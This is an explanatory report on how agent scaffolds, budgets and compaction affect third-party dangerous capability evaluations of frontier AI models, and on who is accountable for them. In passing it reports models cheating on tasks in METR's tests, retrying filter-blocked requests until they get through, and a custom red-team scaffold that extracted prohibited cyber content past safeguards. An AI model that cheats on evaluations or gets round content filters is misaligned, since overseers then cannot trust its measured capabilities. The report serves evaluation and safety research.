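# Who is responsible for the agent scaffold when third parties evaluate frontier models

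## What a scaffold is and how outside evaluations are run

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping someone make a biological weapon. The companies that train the most advanced models run these tests themselves and also invite outside organisations to run them, often in the last weeks before a release. A model on its own can attempt only simple question-and-answer tests, because it only takes in and produces text. For longer tasks, testers wrap the model in software, called a scaffold, that lets it act over many steps. The same model can look harmless or dangerous depending on how good the scaffold is. Developers, outside testers and governments have not settled who should supply the scaffold, maintain it and be responsible for its faults.

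### The model and what surrounds it

Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open AI models, explains that a bare model has no memory between calls and no loop. It can output a request to use a tool, but other software has to run the tool.

An agent's scaffold consists of its prompts, tools, memory, retries and the control loop that decides when to call the model again. Many engineers call this a "harness". Hugging Face notes that some people use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. The distinction doesn't affect who is responsible, so this report uses "scaffold" for both. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, treats the words as synonyms and says that testing an agent means testing the model and the scaffold together.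 It also describes separate machinery that hands out the tasks, records what happens and grades the results. Faults in that machinery are not scaffold faults.

The environment is the setting of the task, such as a simulated computer network. The budget is how much time and money and how many attempts and tokens the model may use on the task. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write. Elicitation is the work of drawing out what a model can do, whether through better prompts, a better scaffold, a bigger budget or extra training. The elicitation gap, which nobody observes directly, is the difference between the score a model got and the score it would have reached under the strongest credible elicitation.

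### One task, step by step

Suppose an evaluator builds a simulated company network of a dozen machines and asks the model to obtain a customer file from a database server, starting from an ordinary employee's laptop. The machines, the accounts and the file are the environment. The scaffold could be something like the standard agent in Inspect, the free evaluation software that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes. AISI's documentation page *ReAct Agent* recommends this agent as the baseline for judging more elaborate ones, and warns that building a better one by hand that works across varied tasks is surprisingly hard.

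The run begins when the scaffold sends the model a prompt with the goal, the rules and a list of tools, here a command line and a text editor. AISI's default prompt also includes instructions to reason before acting and to call a special "submit" tool when finished. If the prompt described the tools badly, the model might write an essay about how an intruder would proceed instead of using them.

The model replies with a request to run a command that lists the machines on the network. This request is only text in an agreed format, and the command has not run yet. Models sometimes say they will run a command but don't request it. Some simple loops treat that as the end of the run, so the model fails the task because of a formatting mistake. AISI's scaffold instead sends a short message telling the model to continue, or to submit if it believes it is done.

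The scaffold then runs the command inside the simulated network and collects the output. Mundane settings can hurt the model's performance at this step. If the scan needs four minutes and the scaffold cuts every command off after two, the model gets back an empty list and may reasonably act as if there is nothing to attack.

The scaffold then adds the output to the conversation so far and sends it all back to the model, which has no other record of its earlier steps. This loop repeats, and after forty steps, for example, the model might open an old backup script that contains a password. A scaffold that shortens long outputs might drop the line with the password.

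By this time the conversation is getting long. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once, and when the window fills AISI's standard agent by default ends the run. The alternative is compaction, which shrinks the conversation so that work can continue. In the version that AISI's *Compaction* documents, it starts by default once the text reaches 90% of the window. The tester can choose among several methods:

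- A model writes a summary of the task, the current state, the discoveries and the next steps, and the summary replaces the history.
- The scaffold deletes old reasoning and old tool results, keeping by default the three most recent results.
- The scaffold discards a share of the messages, by default a fifth.
- The scaffold passes the job to the developer's own interface, which compresses the conversation into a format of its own. AISI lists this only for certain OpenAI and Anthropic models.

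AISI recommends using the developer's compaction method where one exists and summaries otherwise. So even a scaffold written by a public institute may use the developer's software for one important part. The scaffold can also warn the model before compaction so that the model can save notes to a file.

A poor method loses detail. For example, the summary may record that the model found a password but leave out the password itself. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for one of its 2026 models, that each compaction can drop details about why a fix failed or how a component behaves. With that model, it introduced an option in Codex, its coding scaffold, that keeps running notes and leaves the earlier conversation searchable. An evaluator who relies on summaries alone would test the model with a worse memory than a paying customer can have. The difference in scores can be large.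 On a set of puzzle games with no bearing on danger, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with a minimal scaffold and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own context management.

In the network example, the model tries the password on the database server, but the login fails because the account belongs to another machine. A decent scaffold returns the error message and lets the model try elsewhere, while a fragile one crashes. Some failures have nothing to do with the model's skill, such as when a content filter blocks a request. Testers can set AISI's agent to retry blocked requests, since those near the filter's boundary sometimes get through on a second try. The agent allows one submission by default, but testers can allow several, and after each wrong answer the model learns only that it was wrong.

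The run ends when the model submits the file or reaches a limit on tokens, time or messages. If the tester set the limit at fifty messages and the model needed sixty, the run ends with the model one machine away from its target. All of these failures appear the same way in the results table, as a task not completed.

### The parties

The developer is the company that trained the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests the model, such as METR, a research non-profit that measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can complete. A public body is a regulator or a government testing institute, such as the EU AI Office, the US CAISI or the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. These roles overlap,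 since AISI is a public body that also works as an evaluator. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

Public bodies also work together on evaluation methods through a network founded in November 2024. Its ten members include Kenya, Japan, the European Union and the United States. The network has since changed its name and shifted its focus to the science of evaluation (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026).

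### From contract to report

An outside evaluation starts with an agreement. OpenAI describes its terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI offers them payment that does not depend on the results, though some decline it. OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, checking confidentiality and factual accuracy. Its contract excerpts treat work an assessor produces with an unreleased model as confidential. METR (2026) began its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol by noting that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

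Then the developer grants access to some version of the model. The version matters because a public release refuses many dangerous requests, so a test of it may measure the refusals and miss the underlying ability. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up Codex written for outside assessors. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks for more: a version trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, the means to train the model further, and regular talks with the developer's staff about which elicitation techniques work.

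Once the evaluator has access to the model, it adapts its software to it. AISI designs its experiments and drafts its reports before it receives a model, but leaves the final prompts and tool settings open because it can only tune them on the model itself. Tuning the scaffold on the same tasks used for scoring can overstate the model's ability, so AISI keeps practice tasks and test tasks separate. METR does the same in an example protocol from March 2024, and offers a rule of thumb that elicitation is good enough if another team could not quickly and predictably raise the model's score.

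That standard is demanding for the time available. AISI's early plan had a light, automated round that takes one to two weeks including checks and reporting, a standard round with one to two weeks of testing, and an intensive round of several weeks for worrying cases. AISI warned that it had low confidence that the light round's results show the most the model can do. OpenAI currently asks evaluators to at least run a baseline of its models through Codex, whatever else they use (*A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, 2026).

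The same model with the same scaffold and prompt may pass a task once and fail it the next time, so evaluators run each task several times and use success rates. METR's protocol sets the budget for a task to at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it.

METR's protocol calls for a person to read the transcript of each run that fell short of full marks and work out why. The transcript is the step-by-step record of what the model wrote and the responses it received. The reader has to rule out a fault in the task, the scoring, the infrastructure or the scaffold before blaming the model. Anthropic similarly advises engineers that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the most likely explanation is a broken task. Successful runs also need to be read, because the model may have cheated. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete tasks 11.3 hours long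 half the time if runs in which it cheated counted as failures. The estimate rose above 270 hours if those runs counted as successes, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

The evaluator then writes its report, and the developer often includes a summary in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's playbook recommends that a report state the scaffold, the budget, the elicitation methods and the claim the test was meant to support, because a test built to compare models may not show the most that any one of them can do. In a newer arrangement, evaluators work inside the company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four evaluators to do this.

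### Setting a score against a threshold

The developer still decides whether to release the model. Most large developers have a written policy with danger thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company has promised to take certain precautions. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, developers typically assess what the model can do and whether the protections around it are adequate, and they may supplement either assessment with outside tests. A developer can therefore still release a model that crosses a threshold. For example, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra met "Critical", a threshold for cyberattack ability in its policy, and released the model with stronger safeguards.

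METR's 2024 protocol shows how a pile of task results becomes one number to hold against a threshold. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, each level four times as long as the one below, starting at one to four minutes. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds up the averages to get a total, L. The score in hours is then

H = 4^L / 60

One of METR's illustrative models succeeds on all of the easiest tasks, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the next four levels, and none at the hardest two. That gives L = 3.34 and a score of about 1.7 hours. As a very conservative bound, METR was willing to say that a model scoring under one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk (more than 0.1%) of catastrophe.

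If the same imaginary model had a scaffold without compaction, many of its longer runs would end when the context window filled. Its success rate might fall from 50% to 10% on the fourth level and from 10% to zero on the fifth. L would then fall to 2.84 and the score to about 51 minutes, which would put the model on the safe side of the line even though the model itself had not changed. Today's models are far beyond that line, but the arithmetic works the same way wherever a developer draws it.

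METR's protocol allows for this: before comparing a score with a threshold, the developer is supposed to adjust it for the extra ability that further elicitation might bring out. But the size of the adjustment depends on how good the scaffold was, which can't be determined from the score alone. A low score may come from a weak model or a weak scaffold. Telling the two apart takes practice tasks, extra days, knowledge of the model and a person reading transcripts, and the developer, the evaluator or a public body has to be accountable for making sure this work is done.

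## Published tests in which the scaffold changed the score

A tester can measure the scaffold's effect by running one model on the same tasks with two scaffolds and comparing the scores. Published comparisons show differences from zero to 44 percentage points. Most use harmless tasks from coding, science or everyday research, so they apply to dangerous capability evaluations only by analogy. Many also change something besides the scaffold, most often the tools or the budget.

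### Cyberattack tests and the effect of budget

One result comes from a test of a dangerous ability, in which OpenAI ran its own model, GPT-5.5, on its own cyber ranges (simulated networks for a model to break into). In May 2026 it reported that the model did better on long runs when the scaffold used compaction. It concluded that a scaffold without compaction would understate what some models can do.

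OpenAI's post also cites an AISI test on a cyber range, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget. The gain came from letting the model work for longer, not from a change to the scaffold. Confusing the two would lead to the wrong fix, because a larger budget requires money and time, while adding a missing scaffold feature requires engineering work.

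In practice the two are hard to pull apart, because a model can only spend a large budget if its scaffold lets it. Suppose a model has a context window of 200,000 tokens, each step adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, and the scaffold sends the whole conversation back every time. The window is full after 100 steps. By then the model has processed

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) ≈ 10 million tokens

in total. Without compaction the run ends there, and most of a 50-million-token budget goes unspent. An evaluator could raise the budget fivefold, see no change, and wrongly conclude that the model had reached its limit.

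AISI and Irregular, a security company, avoided this trap in the tests behind AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). Each ran its own private cyber tasks with much larger budgets than usual: up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and up to 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI added a compaction tool so that the models could make use of the extra tokens, and Irregular did something similar. About 8% of AISI's tasks were out of reach at 10 million tokens and solved at 50 million. An attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

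success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Every doubling of tokens therefore adds about the same amount, so going from 10 million to 100 million tokens adds about as much as going from 1 million to 10 million.

AISI acknowledges that it can't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution to this result from the model's. But newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older models did with the same type of scaffold, so at least part of the ability to use a large token budget must come from the model.

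AISI's later work *More compute, more capability*, which covers several kinds of task, reports a gain of about 25% on software engineering tasks when the token budget rose from 1 million to 10 million. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit, and help little when feedback is weak or absent.

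Long tasks suffer most from a small budget. AISI compared the fewest tokens that any agent needed for a task with the time the task takes a skilled person, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The relationship was roughly

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^k, with k between 0.7 and 1.0

so a task that takes a person twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI has since written that some frontier evaluations need hundreds of millions. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and so does a scaffold that can't manage a long conversation.

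### CORE-Bench and Claude Code

The best-documented large effect comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. The agent gets a paper's code and data and must install the dependencies, run the code, and answer questions about the output. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that compares AI agents, used its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, which it had built on a Hugging Face library so that it could swap in any model and compare them all on equal terms.

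Claude Opus 4.5 solved 19 of 45 CORE-Bench tasks (42%) with the CORE-Agent scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher from outside the team, then ran the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold, and it solved 35 (78%). HAL checked his result and described it in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (December 2025). HAL's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the cost of the full set as $169 with CORE-Agent and $87 with Claude Code, ignoring discounts for repeated text. The model scored only 33% with a general-purpose scaffold that HAL used across different benchmarks, according to HAL's results page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

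While checking Carlini's runs, the team found that its grading had wrongly failed correct answers on eight tasks and that a ninth had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. It corrected the eight and dropped the ninth. These changes, not the scaffold, raised Claude Code's score from 78% to the often-quoted 95%. The scaffold effect is the rise from 42% to 78%, which HAL measured under the same flawed grading.

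With Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% to 62% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 33% to 47%, but Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 51% to 42%. That drop amounts to four tasks, and HAL ran each combination only once, so it could be chance. The team wasn't sure why Opus 4.5 gained so much. It suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

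Some of the same people then repaired the benchmark in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They fixed or removed the faulty tasks, added ten new ones, and ran three models with three scaffolds each on the resulting 39 tasks. For this comparison they added OpenCode, an open-source coding scaffold that works with models from many companies.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
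|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% (Codex) |

GPT-5.4 solved 20 tasks with CORE-Agent and 37 with Codex at the same reasoning setting. That gap of 44 points is the largest in any of these studies and far too big to be luck. Opus 4.6, on the other hand, got a perfect score with the evaluators' own scaffold and missed three tasks with Anthropic's. The scaffold even decides which model looks better. With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.6 is 49 points ahead of GPT-5.4, and with each developer's own scaffold GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead. (The reasoning settings varied between some of the cells, so differences of a few points mean little.)

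Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent scored 42% on the original benchmark and 82% on the repaired one, where it was only eight points behind Claude Code. The tasks are different, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but part of the original gap with Claude Code may have come from CORE-Agent handling faulty tasks badly.

Nadgir and colleagues also examined how the scaffolds changed the models' behavior. With Codex, GPT-5.4 almost never answered by looking at an image of a chart, but with CORE-Agent it did so 56% of the time. Reading a chart worked well after the paper's code had run cleanly, but it gave the right answer only about half the time when the agent resorted to it after giving up on the code. When the code was broken, agents that found and fixed the cause got the right answer 95% of the time, compared with 68% for agents that discarded the code and wrote their own. Codex runs used direct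 fixes 82% of the time, compared with 49% for CORE-Agent runs.

In one task, the agent had to reproduce an accuracy figure for a classifier. Under CORE-Agent, a fault in the set-up left the links to the data pointing to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. With Codex, the same model ran the program, hit an unrelated crash, worked out the cause and finished the task. Opus 4.6 also met broken links under CORE-Agent, but it noticed them, made new ones and passed.

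A model can also get the same score with two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every task with at least one of their three scaffolds. Part of this comes from having three tries, since an agent can fail a task once and pass it the next time with the same scaffold. But an evaluator who ran only one of these scaffolds would have missed several tasks that the model could do.

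### Large gaps on other tasks

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports one of the more careful experiments, with predictions published in advance. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace tried five models with three scaffolds and gave each combination three attempts at every question. One scaffold was the standard loop that comes with AISI's evaluation software, and Starace wrote the other two. The first of these splits the work between a planner, an actor that uses the tools and a rater that reviews progress. The second makes the model write a full plan before using any tools.

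The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. It excludes runs that crashed because of a software fault on Anthropic's side.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

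Chance alone will usually produce a gap of a few points between the best and worst of three scores, so GPT-5.5 may not have been sensitive to the scaffold at all. The 28-point gap for Opus, from 56% to 84%, is a real difference, but there are two reasons to be careful with it.

Some runs crashed because Anthropic's interface returned an error code that Anthropic's own published software couldn't read. Starace patched the software, but the error kept coming back. Most of the crashes happened with the two newer scaffolds, and counting them as failures shrinks the gap for Opus from 28 points to 14. Excluding the crashed runs seems fairer to the model, but it may also remove some of the harder questions that needed the web.

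Second, the standard loop had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Opus scored almost the same with those two scaffolds, so the tools could explain much of the 28-point advantage over the standard loop. Haiku's results are cleaner evidence that the structure of the loop matters. On the easier questions, it scored 22.6% when it had to plan everything first, well below its score with the planner, actor and rater, which had the same tools.

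The differences in older coding results are about as large. Starace cites Pimpale and colleagues (2025), who reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. Elicitation covers more than the scaffold, so this gap of about 29 points is an upper limit on the scaffold's share.

Scaffolds still produced large score differences in the second half of 2026. *GameLogicBench* (September 2026), a benchmark in which agents write video game logic, gave every run one hour and the same effort setting. Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max solved between 26% and 44% of the tasks depending on whether it ran in Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. The best system overall, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, solved 53%. Qwen therefore appears 8 points behind the leader in its best scaffold and 26 points behind in its worst. Two of the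 three scaffolds came from American developers who presumably had no reason to make them work well with a Chinese competitor's model.

Public leaderboards show more gaps of this size, but they are weaker evidence. The LessWrong post *Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings* compared entries that used the same model on a set of command-line tasks. The spread between scaffolds was 22 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 15 for Claude Opus 4.5, 8 for Claude Opus 4.6, 6 for Qwen3-Coder-480B and 4 for Gemini 3 Pro. Teams often tune their scaffolds to maximize their score, so the entries differ in effort as well as design. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found pass rates between 19% and 45% across seven models and three coding scaffolds, but that range reflects differences between models as well as scaffolds.

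### Small differences and null results

METR has repeatedly checked whether it would get higher scores by using developers' scaffolds. It normally uses two of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop like AISI's standard agent. Triframe has copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them, then carries out only the best one. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. It measured the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete half the time.

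Neither developer's scaffold clearly outperformed METR's. METR resampled its results many times and counted how often each scaffold scored higher. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so METR's scaffold was, if anything, ahead, but the difference could be due to chance. Earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max hadn't shown major improvements either.

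METR tried to give the developers' scaffolds a fair chance. It read transcripts from tasks where those scaffolds did much worse, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces and line breaks, and rescored those runs. The budget was 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Because Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still seemed to be improving near its limit, METR repeated that test with 32 million tokens, and the result barely changed.

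METR could still have missed an effect. It described its software for running Claude Code and Codex as unpolished, and it used plain GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI made for coding. METR doubts that using GPT-5-Codex would have more than doubled the time horizon, but even a doubling would matter a great deal to anyone comparing the result with a danger threshold.

The transcripts suggest one reason the developers' scaffolds didn't score higher. Companies build Claude Code and Codex for people who check in on the work, and METR's tasks have no such person. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code worked through a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

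Two studies of coding scaffolds also found small effects on scores. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 command-line tasks, with a limit of 15 minutes per task. It used three open-source scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, none of them made by either model's developer. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks with Goose and 50% with each of the other two. MiniMax solved 38% with Goose and 46% with each of the others.

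The eight-point gap between OpenCode and Goose amounts to four of the 50 tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 18 points in OpenCode's favour to zero. For Qwen, the interval runs from 12 points in OpenCode's favour to 8 in Goose's. The true difference could easily be big enough to matter, so the study shows that the two scaffolds are roughly comparable but can't show that they are equal.

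Vats and Golev's main finding was that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, roughly 1.1 million against 28,000 when both ran Qwen. The gap may be overstated, because Goose's count, spread over all of its attempts, comes to about 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for an agent that sends the conversation back to the model every time. Goose's counter probably leaves out some of the repeated text, and the paper lists differences in token accounting among the likely causes of the gap. OpenHands and OpenCode differed by less than a factor of two. A large difference in token use would still matter to an evaluator, because under a fixed token budget the scaffold that uses more tokens runs out first, so the difference in token use becomes a difference in score.

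The scaffolds also failed differently, whichever model they ran. Goose tended to stop when it got stuck, OpenHands more often submitted wrong answers or used up its turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. The type of failure matters when judging danger, because a run that ended at the time limit might have succeeded with another hour.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) reports results from a much bigger sample. It covers three models with freely downloadable weights on 642 software tasks, with a limit of 50 minutes per task. The simplest scaffold, mini-swe-agent, has a single command-line tool and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The difference between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for a weaker model called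 Inkling. The scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variation in passes and failures, the model for 2.7% and the task for 32%. Most of the rest was variation from one run to the next.

Scaffolds probably matter more than these numbers suggest, because the tasks had become too easy. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 96% of them with nearly every scaffold, so a better scaffold could hardly raise their scores. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 32 with OpenCode and 21 with Pi, a difference of 22 percentage points. The sample is small, with one attempt per task, but the gap is three times as large as on the full set.

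Dan and colleagues also had to fix problems before they could compare the scaffolds. Two scaffolds wouldn't install on some of the test machines. Pi and OpenCode also supplied a different version of a common program from the one the grader used, and the mismatch caused 13 runs to fail.

Other null results are harder to use. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test on AI research tasks, tried a version of its scaffold that could manage experiments in parallel and saw only marginal effects. It also compared Codex with Claude Code, but with a different model in each, so that comparison can't isolate the scaffold's effect. Starace mentions two other large studies. Gringras (2026) ran six frontier models in four set-ups on safety benchmarks, with nearly 63,000 tests, and found only small scaffold effects when the question format stayed the same. Ndzomga (2026) tried 33 scaffolds across eight benchmarks and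 found that changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the ranking of the models mostly intact. The reversal between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on CORE-Bench is an exception.

### Why some effects are large and others small

Opus 4.5 scored nearly twice as high on CORE-Bench with Claude Code as with HAL's CORE-Agent, but Claude Code showed no clear advantage over ReAct in METR's tests. The tasks were different, and so were the scaffolds Claude Code was compared with. CORE-Agent had instructions written for weaker models, while ReAct was simple and didn't hinder the model. METR also used the scaffold that had worked better for each model in its preliminary tests, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. METR's null result is good evidence that its scaffolds were adequate for those models, but it doesn't show that a different evaluator's scaffold would be.

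Missing scaffold features matter when the model can't make up for them. The bare mini-swe-agent scored about as well as scaffolds with many more tools, probably because a capable model with a command line can search and edit files without special tools. But a model can't enlarge its own context window or give itself web access. This would explain why compaction mattered on OpenAI's cyber ranges, and why the choice between a browser and a search tool may have mattered so much on GAIA.

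Faults also cause large gaps between scores. In these studies, broken links, unreadable error codes and mismatched programs all lowered scores for reasons unrelated to the model. The researchers found these faults by reading transcripts and logs.

The scaffold's effect on the score also depends on task difficulty. It is largest on tasks that the model can only just manage, and very small when the model can do nearly all of the tasks or nearly none. Longer tasks probably increase the effect, because they give the scaffold more chances to lose a password or hit a limit, but none of these studies varied the length of the task while keeping its difficulty the same.

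### Whether stronger models narrow the gap

Some evidence suggests that better models need less help from the scaffold. On the easier GAIA questions, the gap between scaffolds shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the weakest of the three models was the most sensitive to its scaffold. Opus 4.6 repaired the broken links that stopped GPT-5.4.

On harder tasks, stronger models were not consistently less sensitive to the scaffold, contrary to Starace's prediction. Opus had the largest gap on the harder GAIA questions. GPT-5.4, a strong model at the time, scored 44 points lower with CORE-Agent. GPT-6 Astra is stronger still, and on ARC Prize's puzzle games its best score with OpenAI's context management was 37 points above its best with a minimal scaffold.

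AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, current frontier models can complete cyber tasks of roughly 2 hours 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, they can complete tasks of roughly 14 hours at the same rate. For models released over the past year, progress looks about 60% faster when AISI measures it with the larger budget. A model can use that many tokens only if its scaffold can handle very long runs, so a weak scaffold will probably hold back newer models more than it held back older ones.

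A stronger model therefore narrows the gap on tasks it has already mastered, but the gap can stay wide on tasks at the limit of its ability. Dangerous capability evaluations concentrate on these harder tasks because a developer wants to know whether its new model can do something the last one couldn't.

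## Why the right scaffold depends on the claim being tested

Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score nearly doubled when the scaffold changed. Which score an evaluator should report depends on the claim it wants to support. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers describe AI abilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do describes only a test configuration unless it also covers how the testers elicited the ability. In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI divides evaluation claims into three kinds and recommends a different choice of scaffold for each.

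### Capability, comparison and safeguard claims

Let S(m, h, b) be the score of model m with scaffold h and budget b, for a given set of tasks and scoring rules.

A capability claim states the most a model can do under strong elicitation and a stated budget, such as "with 50 million tokens per attempt, this model breaks into our simulated network less than half the time". To test it, the evaluator needs the strongest credible scaffold, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose. OpenAI counts avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure, because a score held down by the scaffold doesn't measure the most the model can do.

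Showing that a model reaches a danger threshold is much easier than showing that it stays below one, because a single scaffold that gets the model there is enough. To show that the model stays below the threshold, an evaluator has to make a case about every scaffold that a capable user might build, including those that nobody has written yet. A developer that wants to release a model without extra precautions usually needs to show that it stays below the threshold.

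A comparison claim is a statement about how models rank under equal conditions, such as that model A scores higher than model B with the same scaffold. The tasks, scoring and budget must also be the same for both models. OpenAI recommends using either one shared scaffold or a fixed set of standard scaffolds chosen in advance. An evaluator that chose scaffolds afterwards could keep trying new ones until its preferred model came first.

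Equal conditions can still suit one model better than another. OpenAI suggests its Codex as a shared scaffold for coding agents, since the code is open and anyone can run it. But METR (2026) points out that OpenAI has optimised Codex for its own models. An evaluator can also test each model in its developer's scaffold, which is often closer to what customers use. This compares whole systems, each made up of a model and its scaffold, and OpenAI asks evaluators to label the comparison that way.

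A safeguard claim is about how well a model's protections hold against a specified kind of misuse. The protections are on for this test, whereas a capability test works best with them off. The scaffold represents the attacker's tools, so the evaluator needs the strongest attack that the specified misuser could credibly carry out within a defined budget, including any software that person would write. When AISI tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, its experts built a custom scaffold and obtained prohibited content across the malicious requests OpenAI supplied. A test with simple prompts would have supported only a claim about simple misuse. OpenAI also warns against giving testers so large a budget that the result exaggerates the danger.

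All three claims require comparable scoring. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide by the member governments of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, distinguishes between generating a model's outputs and scoring them. It says scoring should always use the same criteria and graders for every model, but generation, which includes the prompts and settings, needs to be the same only if the goal of the test requires it. A model's results with a prompt that works badly for it reveal little about what it could do with a good one. An evaluator testing a capability claim may therefore rewrite the prompts and tools for each model but must keep the grading the same, while an evaluator testing a comparison claim should normally hold both constant.

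The guide doesn't cover safeguard tests or tests of agents, although the International Network says that many of its practices apply to agents too. With agents, generation and scoring can be hard to separate. Suppose one scaffold allows three answers, with feedback after each on whether it was wrong, while another allows only one. The first changes how the model works, but it also makes the test easier to pass. Evaluators would do better to treat the number of submissions as part of the budget, which they can then hold equal.

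### The elicitation gap

For a given budget, the elicitation gap of scaffold h is

gap(m, h, b) = max S(m, h′, b) − S(m, h, b)

where the maximum runs over all credible scaffolds h′. The formula covers only the scaffold's share of the problem. A bigger budget or further training could raise the score again.

An evaluator can try only a few of the credible scaffolds, so the best score observed is a lower bound on the best score any of them could produce. If a model scores 30%, 41% and 44% with three scaffolds, the first score is at least 14 points below the best achievable. A fourth scaffold might widen that gap by one point or by twenty. If performance is still improving when evaluators have taken elicitation as far as they feasibly can, OpenAI recommends describing the result as only a lower-bound estimate.

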